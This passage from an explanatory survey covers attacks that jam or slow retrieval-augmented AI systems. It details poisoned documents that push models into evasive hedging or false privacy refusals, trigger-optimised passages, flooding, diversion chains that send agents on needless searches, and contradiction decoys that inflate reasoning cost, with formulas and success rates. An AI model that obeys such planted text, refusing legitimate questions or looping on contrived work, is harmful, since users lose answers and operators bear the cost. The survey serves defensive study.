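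One of DEJA's examples shows how much can depend on the judge. Asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place, the clean system named Bass Lake, California, and scored 5.0. Under attack, it named Bass Lake first and then two other lakes. It also cited an invented archival standards body and advised the user to consult several sources. The judge gave this reply 2.8. The reply is worse, but a reader might still conclude that the film takes place at Bass Lake.

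Zhang and colleagues checked the scores in two ways. In the first, three other judge models rated replies to Natural Questions queries from Llama-2-7B.

| Judge | Soft failures | Hard failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89% | 1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 84% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 5% |

The judge that guided the attack gave the highest soft-failure rate, ten percentage points above the larger model from the same family. Part of that gap arises because the judges classified some replies differently, as either evasive or outright refusals. When both kinds are counted together, the range narrows to between 86% and 92%. For the one generator and question set checked, using the same judge to guide and score the attack inflates the result somewhat but cannot explain most of it.

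In the second check, four graduate students in language processing rated 50 replies from each question set without knowing which documents came from an attack. The soft-failure rates they found were within three percentage points of the judge's on every set. Their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.78 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The students' agreement with one another was 0.79 to 0.84 by Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters.

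These figures are good, but the sample was lopsided. The judge had rated 90% to 96% of the replies as soft failures and only about eight of the 150 as more useful. The check therefore confirms that people find most of the attacked replies evasive, but it gives little evidence of how often the judge would mistake an ordinary, careful answer for a soft failure. A sample with equal numbers of clean and attacked replies would have tested this.

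The line between soft and hard failures is also uncertain. A standard refusal classifier found almost no refusals in DEJA's results, although up to 14% of the HotpotQA replies had an AUS in the hard-failure range. The classifier may detect only safety refusals and miss statements that the information is insufficient.

### When the sources really do disagree

The AUS depends only on the question and the reply, so it cannot show whether the documents justified the caution. Sometimes they do. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, had experts label the search results for 458 queries by whether and why the sources disagreed, and set out the right response in each case:

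- If the sources agree, the system should answer directly.
- If they give different but compatible answers, it should combine them.
- If the topic is contested, it should summarise the main views neutrally.
- If some sources are out of date, it should prefer the newest information.
- If a source is false, it should disregard it.

By this standard, a good reply about where the hot dog originated lays out the rival claims, because historians do disagree. A reply about the release date of a television season should not do the same when the only conflict comes from a web page that confuses the first episode with the last. DEJA is designed to make false information look like a real disagreement. Its planted document is false and the model should disregard it, but because the document describes a dispute, a balanced summary seems appropriate.

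Models make this kind of mistake even without an attacker. With an ordinary prompt, the systems that Cattan and colleagues tested responded in the right way to 59% to 68% of the queries. They often hedged when there was a single correct answer, and they tended to present only one side of contested topics. The best model gave a suitably balanced reply to only 36% of the questions on those topics.

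Newer models are better at working out why sources disagree, but they still miss many false ones. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, took 96 queries whose sources agreed and rewrote one source for each to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the problem as misinformation in 52% of cases and raised false alarms on 3% of the unaltered queries. It reported no conflict in 28% of cases and chose another explanation, such as a difference of opinion, in the remaining 20%. The altered sources only stated a wrong fact. A document that claims the other sources are in dispute could be harder to classify, or easier, since the model can check that claim.

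To resist DEJA, a system must judge which source to believe as well as detect that sources contradict each other. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes a method that classifies retrieved evidence as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory with up to 91% accuracy. But a DEJA document contradicts the others, so a system that labelled the evidence correctly and then hedged would still give the attacker the evasive reply they want.

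It would also be unsafe to train models to hedge less. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models a passage altered to support a wrong answer, alongside four passages that contained no answer. Even when told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. When the evidence was missing but not misleading, they answered at most 3%. A check against the model's own memory reduced the 41.6% to 13.3% but also rejected many correct answers.

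Setiawan's models should have been cautious, because the only passage with an answer was false and nothing in the prompt contradicted it. Under DEJA, several genuine documents support the answer and one claims that the matter is unsettled. How cautious a model should be depends on how many independent sources disagree and how credible they are. A single document claiming that there is a dispute is weak evidence that one exists.

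## Flooding the results and blocking whole topics

The attacks described so far can work with one planted document and leave most of the genuine ones in the prompt. An attacker who can plant several documents may instead crowd out the genuine ones, which is called flooding. The planted documents then only have to rank above those that contain the answer.

Suppose the retriever passes on k documents, and a useful document would normally be in position r. If m planted documents score above it, it reaches the generator only when

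r + m ≤ k

so the attacker needs k − r + 1 planted documents to remove it. The table applies this to the question about hot water, with k = 5 and planted reviews that all outrank the genuine documents.

| Planted reviews | Genuine documents that reach the generator |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cold showers, failed boiler, complaints to the council, hot water gone by eight |
| 2 | Cold showers, failed boiler, complaints to the council |
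| 3 | Cold showers, failed boiler |
| 4 | Cold showers |
| 5 | None |

Flooding pushes out the best-matching document last, so the traveller can still find out about the cold showers even with four planted reviews. But only the fourth-ranked document mentions that the hot water runs out by eight, and two planted reviews are enough to push it out of the results. Questions that need facts from two documents are also easier to block, because the attacker only has to push out the lower-ranked one.

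A generator that receives no relevant evidence may still answer from its training instead of refusing, unless the operator has told it to use only the documents. Flooding with irrelevant text should therefore work best on facts that can't have been in the model's training data, such as the state of one hotel's boiler.

### Flooding with refusals

Planted documents can also give the model reasons to refuse, as in the refusal version of PoisonedRAG, the false-answer attack by Zou and colleagues. Suo and colleagues tested this version with one passage per question, while the TabooRAG study used five, enough to fill a five-document prompt. The five passages still blocked fewer questions on average than a single TabooRAG document, so repeating a weak reason to refuse was less effective than giving one stronger reason.

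Adding more blockers can weaken the attack. Shafran and colleagues planted up to three optimised blockers for the same question. With three blockers in a five-document prompt, the models answered more often than with one, even though they had only two genuine documents instead of four. Any gain from removing genuine documents was smaller than the loss from combining the blockers.

### Silver noise

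A flood can also consist entirely of true statements. The SafeRAG benchmark of Liang and colleagues includes an attack called silver noise, which fills the results with versions of one part of the answer. They designed it to get past filters that remove irrelevant passages, since each planted text helps answer the question.

To make the noise, Liang and colleagues split the eight pieces of genuine evidence for each answer into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. They took the statement closest to the question by cosine similarity and had DeepSeek write ten different passages based on it.

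A hotel owner could hide complaints about the showers by planting ten reviews that all mention the slow check-in, which is a real problem. When a traveller asks what guests dislike about the hotel, the assistant replies that they find check-in slow and doesn't mention the showers. The assistant hasn't refused or evaded the question, and its reply contains nothing false, but it is incomplete, and the traveller has little chance of noticing.

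Liang and colleagues measure the effect on retrieval with a score that combines the share of genuine evidence the retriever returned with the share of attack texts it left out:

RA = [ recall(genuine) + 1 − recall(attack) ] / 2

If the retriever returns one of the eight genuine texts and five of the ten planted ones, the score is (0.125 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.31. A retriever that returned nothing would score 0.5. The score is a poor measure of lost answers because an empty result can score higher than one that contains some evidence.

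### Blocking every question that contains a word

Flooding and most blockers target one question at a time. The hotel's owner might prefer to block every question that names the hotel, whether about the showers, the parking or the breakfast. The owner can't copy the query into the document, because they don't know what users will ask. Repeating the hotel's name doesn't work either. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) tried this with three names, and the retriever never put the document in the top five. The retriever ranks texts by their overall meaning, so one shared word is not enough.

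Phantom instead searches for a string of tokens that draws the document towards any query containing the chosen word, known as the trigger. The attacker takes a set of unrelated queries, makes a second copy of each with the trigger added, and minimises

L = (1/n) · Σ [ sim(p, qᵢ) − sim(p, qᵢ + t) ]

where p is the planted document, t is the trigger and the sum runs over n queries. The value falls as the document moves closer to the queries with the trigger and further from those without it. The search uses the retriever's gradients to estimate which token swaps will help, so the attacker needs white-box access to the retriever.

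A trigger word works only if adding it to a query moves the query's vector far enough that some point in the embedding space is close to queries with the word and far from the others. A distinctive brand name may do this, but a word that barely changes the vector will not.

The string also has to be fairly long. With "Xbox" as the trigger, a string of 32 tokens failed to get the document into the top five for 82% of queries, one of 128 tokens failed for 4%, and one of 256 never failed. The attacker has to know the retriever but not the other documents in the corpus. A document made for the Contriever retriever appeared in the top five only 16% of the time on a further-trained version of Contriever, and never on two other retrievers. But a document prepared using MS-MARCO reached the top five for every triggered query on a different corpus, Natural Questions.

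Phantom produces the refusal by adding a plain command to say that the answer is not known. Some of the attack's other goals, such as making the model threaten the user, needed another optimised string to overcome the model's training, but refusals did not need one on any of the four open models. Chaudhari and colleagues think this is because RAG systems already tend to decline to answer when they are unsure.

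They planted one document per trigger, using "iphone", "netflix" and "spotify", and tested 25 natural queries for each in three runs. The table averages the refusal rates over the three triggers. The last column gives an estimate of how many of the questions that the system would otherwise have answered were blocked.

| Generator | Refused without attack | Refused under attack | Blocked, of those otherwise answered |
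|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 95% | at least 94% |
| Gemma-2B | 51% | 91% | at least 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 83% | at least 81% |
| Gemma-7B | 55% | 77% | at least 50% |

Gemma-7B refused 54.6% of questions without the attack and 77.3% under it. This gives an estimate of (77.3 − 54.6)/(100 − 54.6), or 50%, for the share of otherwise answered questions that the attack blocked. The estimate is a minimum because it assumes that every question refused without the attack was also refused under it. Both Gemma models refused about half the questions without the attack, so their raw refusal rates overstate its effect.

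The same approach was weaker on larger commercial models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of the triggered queries and GPT-4 refused 11% to 25%. Chaudhari and colleagues did not report how many the models would have refused without the attack. They also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product that answers questions from a user's own files, but those experiments produced biased opinions and leaked documents, not refusals.

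### From a word to a subject

Queries about the same topic can use many different words. *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is designed to target any query about a topic such as the US Republican Party, including queries that mention only a politician or a phrase such as "red states". The attacker knows the retriever but not the generator.

The attacker collects common words on the subject from news sites or Wikipedia, then optimises one passage for each word, much as Phantom does. Passages for related words often have similar vectors, so the attacker groups them and optimises one merged passage per group. Ten merged passages reached 98.2% of the target queries, while ten unmerged passages reached 29.6% and 200 unmerged passages reached only about 72%.

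Success again depended heavily on the retriever. On Natural Questions, at least one planted passage appeared in the top ten for 99.9% of triggered queries with Contriever, 75% with ANCE and 17% with DPR. The ten planted passages made up 0.04% of the corpus, which implies a corpus of about 25,000 passages. The Natural Questions corpus that Shafran and colleagues used was about a hundred times larger, so the planted passages here probably competed with far fewer genuine ones.

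Xue and colleagues hand-wrote the part that causes the refusal. They stated that the retrieved material is private, so that a model trained to protect personal information would decline to answer. The next table shows how often each model refused triggered queries. Without the attack, no model refused more than 0.3% of them.

| Generator | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.5% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
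| Llama-2-7B | 82.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4 | 74.6% | 72.9% | 71.7% |

GPT-4's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute Claude's very high refusal rate to stronger safety training.

For comparison, BadRAG planted a command to ignore the context, which made GPT-4 refuse only 2.4% of the time. This is a weak test of plain commands, because a model that ignores its documents can still answer from memory, and GPT-4 got 89% of the questions right. Phantom's command to say the answer is unknown is a better comparison, and it worked on at most 25% of queries with GPT-4. The false privacy claim seems to have been more effective on GPT-4, although BadRAG planted ten passages while Phantom planted one, and the two studies used different queries.

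All these rates come from the teams that designed the attacks. Zhang and colleagues later retested trigger-based attacks in their benchmark.

### A trigger the user has to type

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker also chooses a phrase that goes into the query. It targets agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. An agent may store worked examples of earlier tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as a guide. The attacker plants false examples that contain an optimised trigger phrase, and the attack begins when a user's request contains the same phrase.

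The attacker chooses this phrase mainly to move triggered queries away from ordinary ones in the embedding space and close to each other, so that a few planted examples can be retrieved for all of them. The attacker also prefers phrases that read naturally and make the model produce the chosen output. The search requires white-box access to an embedding model, but phrases optimised on one model often worked on others.

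Chen and colleagues count retrieval as successful only if every retrieved example is a planted one, which leaves no genuine example to correct the model. Across three kinds of agent, 81% of triggered queries met this standard, and 63% of attacks had the intended final effect.

Only one of the three agents answered questions. Its planted examples contained reasoning that mentioned the trigger and then reached a bad answer, for the model to copy. The attack counted as successful if the agent gave either a wrong answer or an unhelpful one such as "I don't know", so there is no separate refusal rate. The agent also made many mistakes without any attack.

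| Model and retriever | Only planted examples retrieved | Wrong or unhelpful under attack | Wrong without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, DPR | 66% | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, REALM | 65% | 71% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B, DPR | 58% | 72% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B, REALM | 67% | 73% | 49% |

The attack seems to have added 20 to 30 percentage points to the ordinary error rate. The success rate includes those ordinary errors. In the same test, a rival method's planted examples filled the results for only 2.8% of queries with GPT-3.5 and REALM, but its success rate was 44%, close to the agent's ordinary error rate of 40%.

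AgentPoison is also awkward as a jamming attack because few users would happen to type the optimised phrase it needs, whereas they do ask about Netflix or a hotel. The attacker therefore has to be the user, or control some of the text in the user's request.

### A hundred documents for two thousand questions

Shafran and colleagues needed a new blocker for each question and left open whether one blocker could work on many. Phantom and BadRAG partly answer this, since one of their documents can serve every question that contains a given word. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using 100 planted texts to target up to 2,000 questions on unrelated subjects. Its attacker knows the retriever and has a list of target questions, but has no access to the corpus.

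The main problem is dividing up the questions. A text that has to be close to 20 questions can manage it only if those questions are already fairly close together. The standard k-means method groups similar questions but produces groups of very different sizes, and the texts for the largest groups tend to fail. MutedRAG's grouping likewise saved the most where the questions were already similar. Geng and colleagues therefore fix the minimum size of each group in advance:

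1. They pick one question at random to start each group. With 2,000 questions and 100 texts, that makes 100 groups of 20.
2. They fill the first group by repeatedly adding the unassigned question with the highest average similarity to the questions already in it.
3. They do the same for the second group, and so on through the list.
4. If any questions are left over, they add each one to the group it fits best.

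The first group can include any of the questions, but the last contains only those left over, so the later groups are probably less coherent.

Each planted text has two parts. One part influences the generator and is the same in every text. The other is for retrieval and is optimised to raise the text's average similarity to its group. Each optimisation starts from the string found for the previous group instead of from blank tokens. For denial of service, Geng and colleagues use the handwritten commands from the blocker-document study, and they use a judge model to check whether the system answered.

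At least one planted text reached the prompt for more than 90% of the target questions, in corpora with millions of texts. The attack's reported success rate is also above 90%, but that is for its default goal of inserting a malicious link, not for causing refusals. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the best command for causing refusals worked on 70% to 82% of queries. If it worked equally well here and retrieval succeeded 90% of the time, the attack would block roughly 63% to 74% of the questions. The true rate could differ a good deal, because the two studies used different models and retrieved different numbers of documents.

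This is still not a fully universal blocker. The same command to decline can work for any subject, but a document close to one set of questions is usually far from most others and so is unlikely to be retrieved for them. The attacker needs about one text for every 20 questions and has to know the retriever, and an injection filter may catch the command. It remains an open question whether the optimised strings of Shafran and colleagues could work across many questions.

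The optimised retrieval strings in these attacks also tend to be gibberish, but this may be avoidable. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Adversarial Decoding*, build the document one token at a time, using scores for readability and for similarity to queries that contain the trigger. They need only the embedding model's outputs, not its parameters. A perplexity filter caught 13% of their RAG documents, and a GPT-4o readability check caught none. They tested biased opinions and misinformation, not refusals. But Phantom's experiments suggest that refusals are easier to produce, so the same method would probably work for jamming.

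### Hiding the useful document

An attacker can also make the useful document harder to find without changing the rest of the corpus. Many sites let outsiders add to someone else's text by editing a wiki page or replying in a discussion thread. If the review site stores each review together with its replies, the hotel's owner could reply to the complaint about cold showers with text that stops the retriever from returning the complaint or the reply.

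The attack in *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026; not the TabooRAG team) does this by adding ten tokens to the end of a document. The attacker can read the document but does not know the users' queries, the retriever or the rest of the corpus. Embedding models tend to group texts by subject, so tokens that move a document out of its subject's cluster on one model may do the same on others.

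The attacker has a language model write several questions that the document could answer, then uses a surrogate model, g, to look for the edited document d′ that solves

min over d′ of [ max over X of sim( g(d′), g(X) ) ]

where X is any text on the same subject. In other words, the attacker lowers the document's similarity to whichever question is currently closest to it. The search alternates between two steps. It changes the ten added tokens to push the document away from the questions, then rewrites the questions to bring them closer again. This makes it harder for the tokens to succeed against only one particular wording. The search takes about 23 seconds per document.

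Li and colleagues edited every document relevant to four sets of difficult questions, on economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The table shows the average share of relevant documents that each retriever placed in its top 50.

| Retriever | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 15% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 11% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 6% |
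| SFR-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 5% |
| Embedding-Gemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | 5% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 1% |

The effect is mostly small. It was largest on Qwen1.5-7B, possibly in part because the surrogate was a smaller model from the same family. Li and colleagues suggest that the most resistant retriever, Qwen3-Embedding, may have been trained against this kind of edit.

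Adding more tokens made little difference, and tokens in the middle of a document worked less well than those at either end. Li and colleagues also adapted PoisonedRAG by asking a language model to write text that would make the document harder to find. The text made the document easier to find, perhaps because the model wrote about the document's subject and so made the document more relevant.

A reranker, a second model that sorts the retrieved documents more carefully, offers limited help because it can't restore a document it never receives. With Embedding-Gemma and a reranker, the quality of the top 50 results still fell on all four question sets.

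The experiments measured retrieval, not answers, so they don't show how many questions a RAG system would fail to answer. Counting only the documents that fall out of the top 50 may understate the damage to a system that passes just five documents to the model, since a drop from third place to eighth removes a document from the prompt. But systems often split long documents into short passages, such as the 100-token ones in the UniC-RAG tests. Ten tokens at the end of a long article would then affect only its last passage.

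The attack is also harder when more documents contain the answer. To hide the answer about hot water, the owner would have to reply under every review that mentions it and also alter the news item about the council. The attack is better suited to a fact that appears in only one place, such as a single wiki page. Nothing suspicious would then appear in the prompt, because the retriever would not return the only altered document.

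## CREEP and CODE: documents that make answers slow and expensive

Attacks that make answers slow and expensive can reduce a system's availability while leaving its answers correct, unlike attacks that cause refusals or evasive replies. Reasoning models are the natural targets because they write out intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens, before they reply. Users often can't see these tokens, but the operator pays for them. In the hotel example, the traveller would still learn that the showers are cold, but might wait minutes instead of seconds.

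### Puzzles hidden in web pages

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), first released in February 2025, introduced this way of attacking reasoning models. Earlier attacks on a model's running costs tended to spoil the answer or pad it with visible text. OverThink hides a decoy problem in a page the application will read, along with a pretext for solving it without mentioning it in the reply. The attacker must be able to edit the page and query either the target model or a substitute.

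Long decoy problems work better than hard ones. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on Sudoku puzzles, but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models keep going when they can check each small step and go back to correct it.

On OpenAI's o1, a general-purpose decoy increased reasoning 46-fold on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, from about 160 tokens to 7,440. On FreshQA, which supplied longer articles, the increase was 13-fold, from 570 tokens to 7,150. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the multiplier depends heavily on how much reasoning the question needed without it.

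Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. Under attack, o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 used 3,610, while Claude 3.7 used 1,710 and Claude Fable 5 used 3,900. Running o1 at low instead of high effort roughly halved the tokens it used under attack, but it still used 14 times as many as it normally does at low effort. Three commercial and open-source guardrails failed to detect the decoys. Paraphrasing the retrieved text eliminated the extra reasoning caused by general-purpose decoys, with some loss of accuracy. Decoys built into a page's own facts still increased reasoning by half after paraphrasing.

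Kumar and colleagues put their decoys directly into the text that the model received, so their experiments don't show whether a retriever would have selected that text. In the next two attacks, a retriever had to select the attacker's text before the model received it.

### CODE: a contradiction with no solution

*CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses contradictions instead of puzzles. (This is a different team from those behind DEJA and the poisoning benchmark.) The attacker plants one document per question and can query the system, but has no access to its parameters or instructions. All the questions have numerical answers.

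Suppose the traveller asks how many of the hotel's rooms have a bath. The planted document gives three figures (40, 38 and 36), each based on a different way of counting. It also states that exactly two of them are true, but its evidence supports only one. No reading fits both the statement and the evidence, so a model that tries to reconcile them keeps rechecking.

Three language-model agents build the document:

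1. The first designs the contradiction and attaches one of the figures to the reference value, apparently the correct answer.
2. The second turns the design into fluent prose that stays close to the question's wording, so that the retriever selects it.
3. The third rewrites the style, for example by adding audit language that invites more checking. It tries each version on the target and keeps the one that uses the most reasoning tokens.

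The third agent needs the target's token counts. Commercial APIs return them, but an ordinary user of a support assistant would probably have to use the response delay instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue, another dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The retriever selected every planted document. The table gives the HotpotQA results.

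| Model | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase | Accuracy, clean to attacked | Questions above 10 times their clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 20.8× | 50% to 75% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9× | 57% to 72% | 64% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 24.7× | 54% to 78% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10.4× | 50% to 62% | 71% |
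| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.5× | 72% to 81% | 51% |

On MuSiQue, the increases ranged from 5.3 to 21.6 times. The contradiction caused most of the effect, and the style search added less.

Accuracy rose on every model and both question sets, most likely because the planted document contained the answer. Zhang and colleagues say the attack leaves performance intact, but they tested this only with documents that contained the right number. An attacker who doesn't know the answer, or wants to hide it, can't count on the same result.

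They also report larger multiples, up to 43 times, by calculating the increase for each question and then averaging. Suppose one question goes from 100 tokens to 2,000 and another from 2,000 to 4,000. The increases are 20 times and 2 times, which average 11 times, but the total number of tokens rises from 2,100 to 6,000, or 2.9 times. The table uses the increase in the total, which is the figure that matters to an operator.

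On HotpotQA, four defences reduced the cost but did not bring it back to normal. Three were instructions in the prompt. The fourth filtered the retrieved passages and was based on an earlier defence, TrustRAG.

| Model | No defence | "Be concise" | Very short steps | Stated token budget | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8× | 8.6× | 8.5× | 14.6× | 5.3× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9× | 4.5× | 4.4× | 5.6× | 4.0× |
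| Qwen-Plus | 24.7× | 3.3× | 2.9× | 3.5× | 4.0× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4× | 5.4× | 5.4× | 7.8× | 8.4× |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5× | 3.4× | 3.9× | 2.1× | 4.1× |

No defence was best on every model. If the multiples compare defended attacks with undefended clean runs, they overstate how well the prompt instructions counter the attacks, because asking a model to be brief shortens its ordinary reasoning too.

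### CREEP: training a model to write the documents

*Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREEP, which trains a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write the planted documents. The attacker can publish documents, query the system, and see its replies, cited sources and token counts. The trained model either rewrites a document the system already retrieves or writes a new one. It can add a decoy problem or contradictory statements, or choose its own way of making the question expensive to answer.

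Liu and colleagues train the writer by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for documents that work:

reward = retrieved × (purity + 0.3) × token ratio

Here "retrieved" is 1 or 0, and the token ratio compares the length of the whole output with its normal length. Purity gets 0.5 if the answer is unchanged and another 0.5 if the reply shows no sign of tampering. Training keeps the three best documents so far and scores new ones against them.

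A document that doubles the output without leaving a trace scores 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, while one that multiplies the output by ten but ruins the answer and makes the attack noticeable scores 0.3 × 10 = 3. The formula can therefore favour an attack that produces much longer output over one that looks harmless, and the results show this to some extent.

The tests used 100 questions per set, and Contriever returned five documents for each question. The next table covers newly written documents on Natural Questions for all four target models. The percentages include only questions for which the retriever selected the planted document.

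| Model | Contradictions: output | Answer unchanged | No sign of tampering | Free choice of method: output | Answer unchanged | No sign of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.1× | 75% | 25% | 7.6× | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.5× | 84% | 62% | 1.2× | 98% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2× | 64% | 47% | 1.0× | 94% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.9× | 51% | 34% | 1.2× | 88% | 90% |

The output multiples are averages over all questions, including those for which the retriever missed the document. The retriever selected the contradictory documents for 85% to 92% of questions.

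Liu and colleagues' headline figure of 13 times applies only to GPT-5, and their claim that the attack preserves the answer doesn't hold for the contradictory documents. On DeepSeek-R1, these documents made the output less than twice as long and changed the answer about half the time, so they are better at corrupting answers than at raising costs. The free-choice documents preserved most answers but raised costs substantially only on GPT-5. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large increase to its usually short answers, which leave more room for growth.

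CODE's per-question average for DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA was 25 times, compared with 1.9 times for CREEP. The gap is weak evidence of which kind of contradiction is stronger, because CODE used numerical questions and refined each document against its target, while CREEP's trained writer had to work on models it had not seen.

Liu and colleagues also adapted OverThink by inserting its general-purpose decoy into documents that the system had already retrieved. The retriever selected the altered documents for only 3% of Natural Questions queries, 42% of HotpotQA queries and no MS-MARCO queries. Apparently, a decoy that works well inside a prompt can stop its document from being retrieved. The study tested no defences.

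### From tokens to answers per minute

CODE's result for DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA gives a rough idea of what a token multiplier does to a service with fixed computing power. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The servers generate 10,000 tokens a second in total, however long the replies are.
- Each reply contains 100 answer tokens as well as its reasoning tokens.
- Reading the prompt takes no computing power.
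- There are always more questions waiting than the system can answer.

A normal reply then takes 483 tokens and an attacked one 8,096. If a share p of the questions retrieves a planted document, the system can answer

600,000 / [ 483 + p × (8,096 − 483) ]

questions per minute.

| Questions attacked | Average tokens per reply | Answers per minute | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 483 | 1,242 | – |
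| 1% | 559 | 1,073 | 14% |
| 10% | 1,244 | 482 | 61% |
| All | 8,096 | 74 | 94% |

The reported 20.8-fold increase falls to 16.8-fold when answer tokens are included. Its effect on capacity depends on how many users ask the targeted questions. CODE needs one document per question, so an attacker could realistically affect a tenth of the traffic only where a few questions are very common, as on a support site.

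Users who ask those questions notice the delay, even if the questions are a small share of the traffic. If each reply is generated at 50 tokens a second, the answer takes 162 seconds instead of 10. Kumar and colleagues add that long replies can delay other requests in the queue.

### Agents that choose their own searches

An agentic RAG system decides what to search for, reads the results, and searches again until it judges that it has enough information. A planted document can therefore cause extra rounds of searching as well as longer reasoning. Retrieved text may also stay in the prompt for later rounds, so the system processes it repeatedly, which adds to the cost.

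*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) plants text that makes an agent treat its task as unfinished, so it keeps working. Across eight models, attacks tailored to each one increased the number of steps 3.6-fold on average and 25-fold at most. Tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, were harder to prolong than open-ended research. The tests used simulated tool results, so the figures measure the agents' behaviour rather than the cost of a live service. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack made shopping, email and operating-system agents use up to ten times as many reasoning tokens, with accuracy close to normal.

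Extra searches can also prevent the agent from answering correctly. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) plant a series of documents that each lead the agent to search for something further from the question. The full attack ends with a document containing a false answer, but one experiment left that document out and used only the diversion. The table shows how often the correct answer still appeared in the reply.

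| Agent and model | Question set | No attack | Diverted searches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 68% | 24% |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | MuSiQue | 32% | 10% |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 60% | 9% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | HotpotQA | 71% | 61% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | MuSiQue | 23% | 13% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 57% | 41% |

WebThinker, which is built for reasoning models, recovered more often. More diversions did not reliably do more damage. With the false-answer document back in place, the ReAct agent gave the correct HotpotQA answer 20% to 24% of the time whether the chain had no intermediate documents or four. Choi and colleagues measured answers, but not the tokens or delay added by the extra searches.

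### When a limit withholds the answer

The obvious defence is to limit how many tokens or searches the system can use, but the limit has to cover the whole task. *Beyond Max Tokens*, a 2026 paper on malicious tools, describes an attack that makes an agent call the same tool repeatedly. If each turn is limited to M tokens, an agent that takes n turns can still produce n × M tokens.

A cap on the whole task limits the cost, but it can stop the model before it writes an answer. Going by CODE's HotpotQA results, if an operator could cap every question at ten times the reasoning it normally needs, the cap would interrupt 94% of attacked questions on DeepSeek-R1 and 51% on GPT-5.1. Unless the system makes the model answer with what it has, the user gets nothing and the operator still pays for ten times the normal reasoning. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that users may pay for incomplete or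 empty responses. A lower cap would save money but interrupt more of honest users' difficult questions.

The budget in CODE's defence tests was only a request in the prompt. A model can finish early to meet such a request, which avoids the abrupt cut-off, but it can also exceed the budget, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

Search limits involve the same trade-off. An agent allowed five searches that spends them all on planted diversions has none left for the hot water. Agents run out of searches even without an attacker. In *Mango* (2026), a study of website navigation, agents exhausted their budget before finding the information in 52% of the 323 failures inspected. Raising the limit may not help much, though. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research in Korean, doubling the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered accuracy by 1% for one model and raised it by 4% for another.

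Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, tested hard token limits under attack. Their system gives each part of a task a token budget based on normal runs and keeps a small reserve that all parts share for recovering from interruptions. With no attack, the limits barely changed the success rate (76%) or token use of an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash.

The effect of the limits depended on the type of attack. When a tool returned one enormous output, the limits cut token use by 77% and lowered the success rate by only three percentage points. When the attacker instead planted up to four large texts that stayed in the agent's context, the attack alone lowered the success rate from 76% to 57%. Adding the limits cut token use by 23% but lowered the success rate further, to 43%.

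A spending cap for a whole service can spread the damage to users who never retrieve a planted document. Suppose the operator in the throughput example sets a daily budget 20% above normal use, and 10% of questions are attacked. The average reply now uses 2.6 times the usual number of tokens, so the budget runs out after about 47% of the day's questions. The assistant then can't answer anyone for the rest of the day.

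## How jamming is measured

TabooRAG blocks 76% of Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2, or 87% if the count includes questions that the model had declined to answer without any attack. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lost answer, so success rates from different studies are often not comparable.

### Deciding whether a reply is an answer

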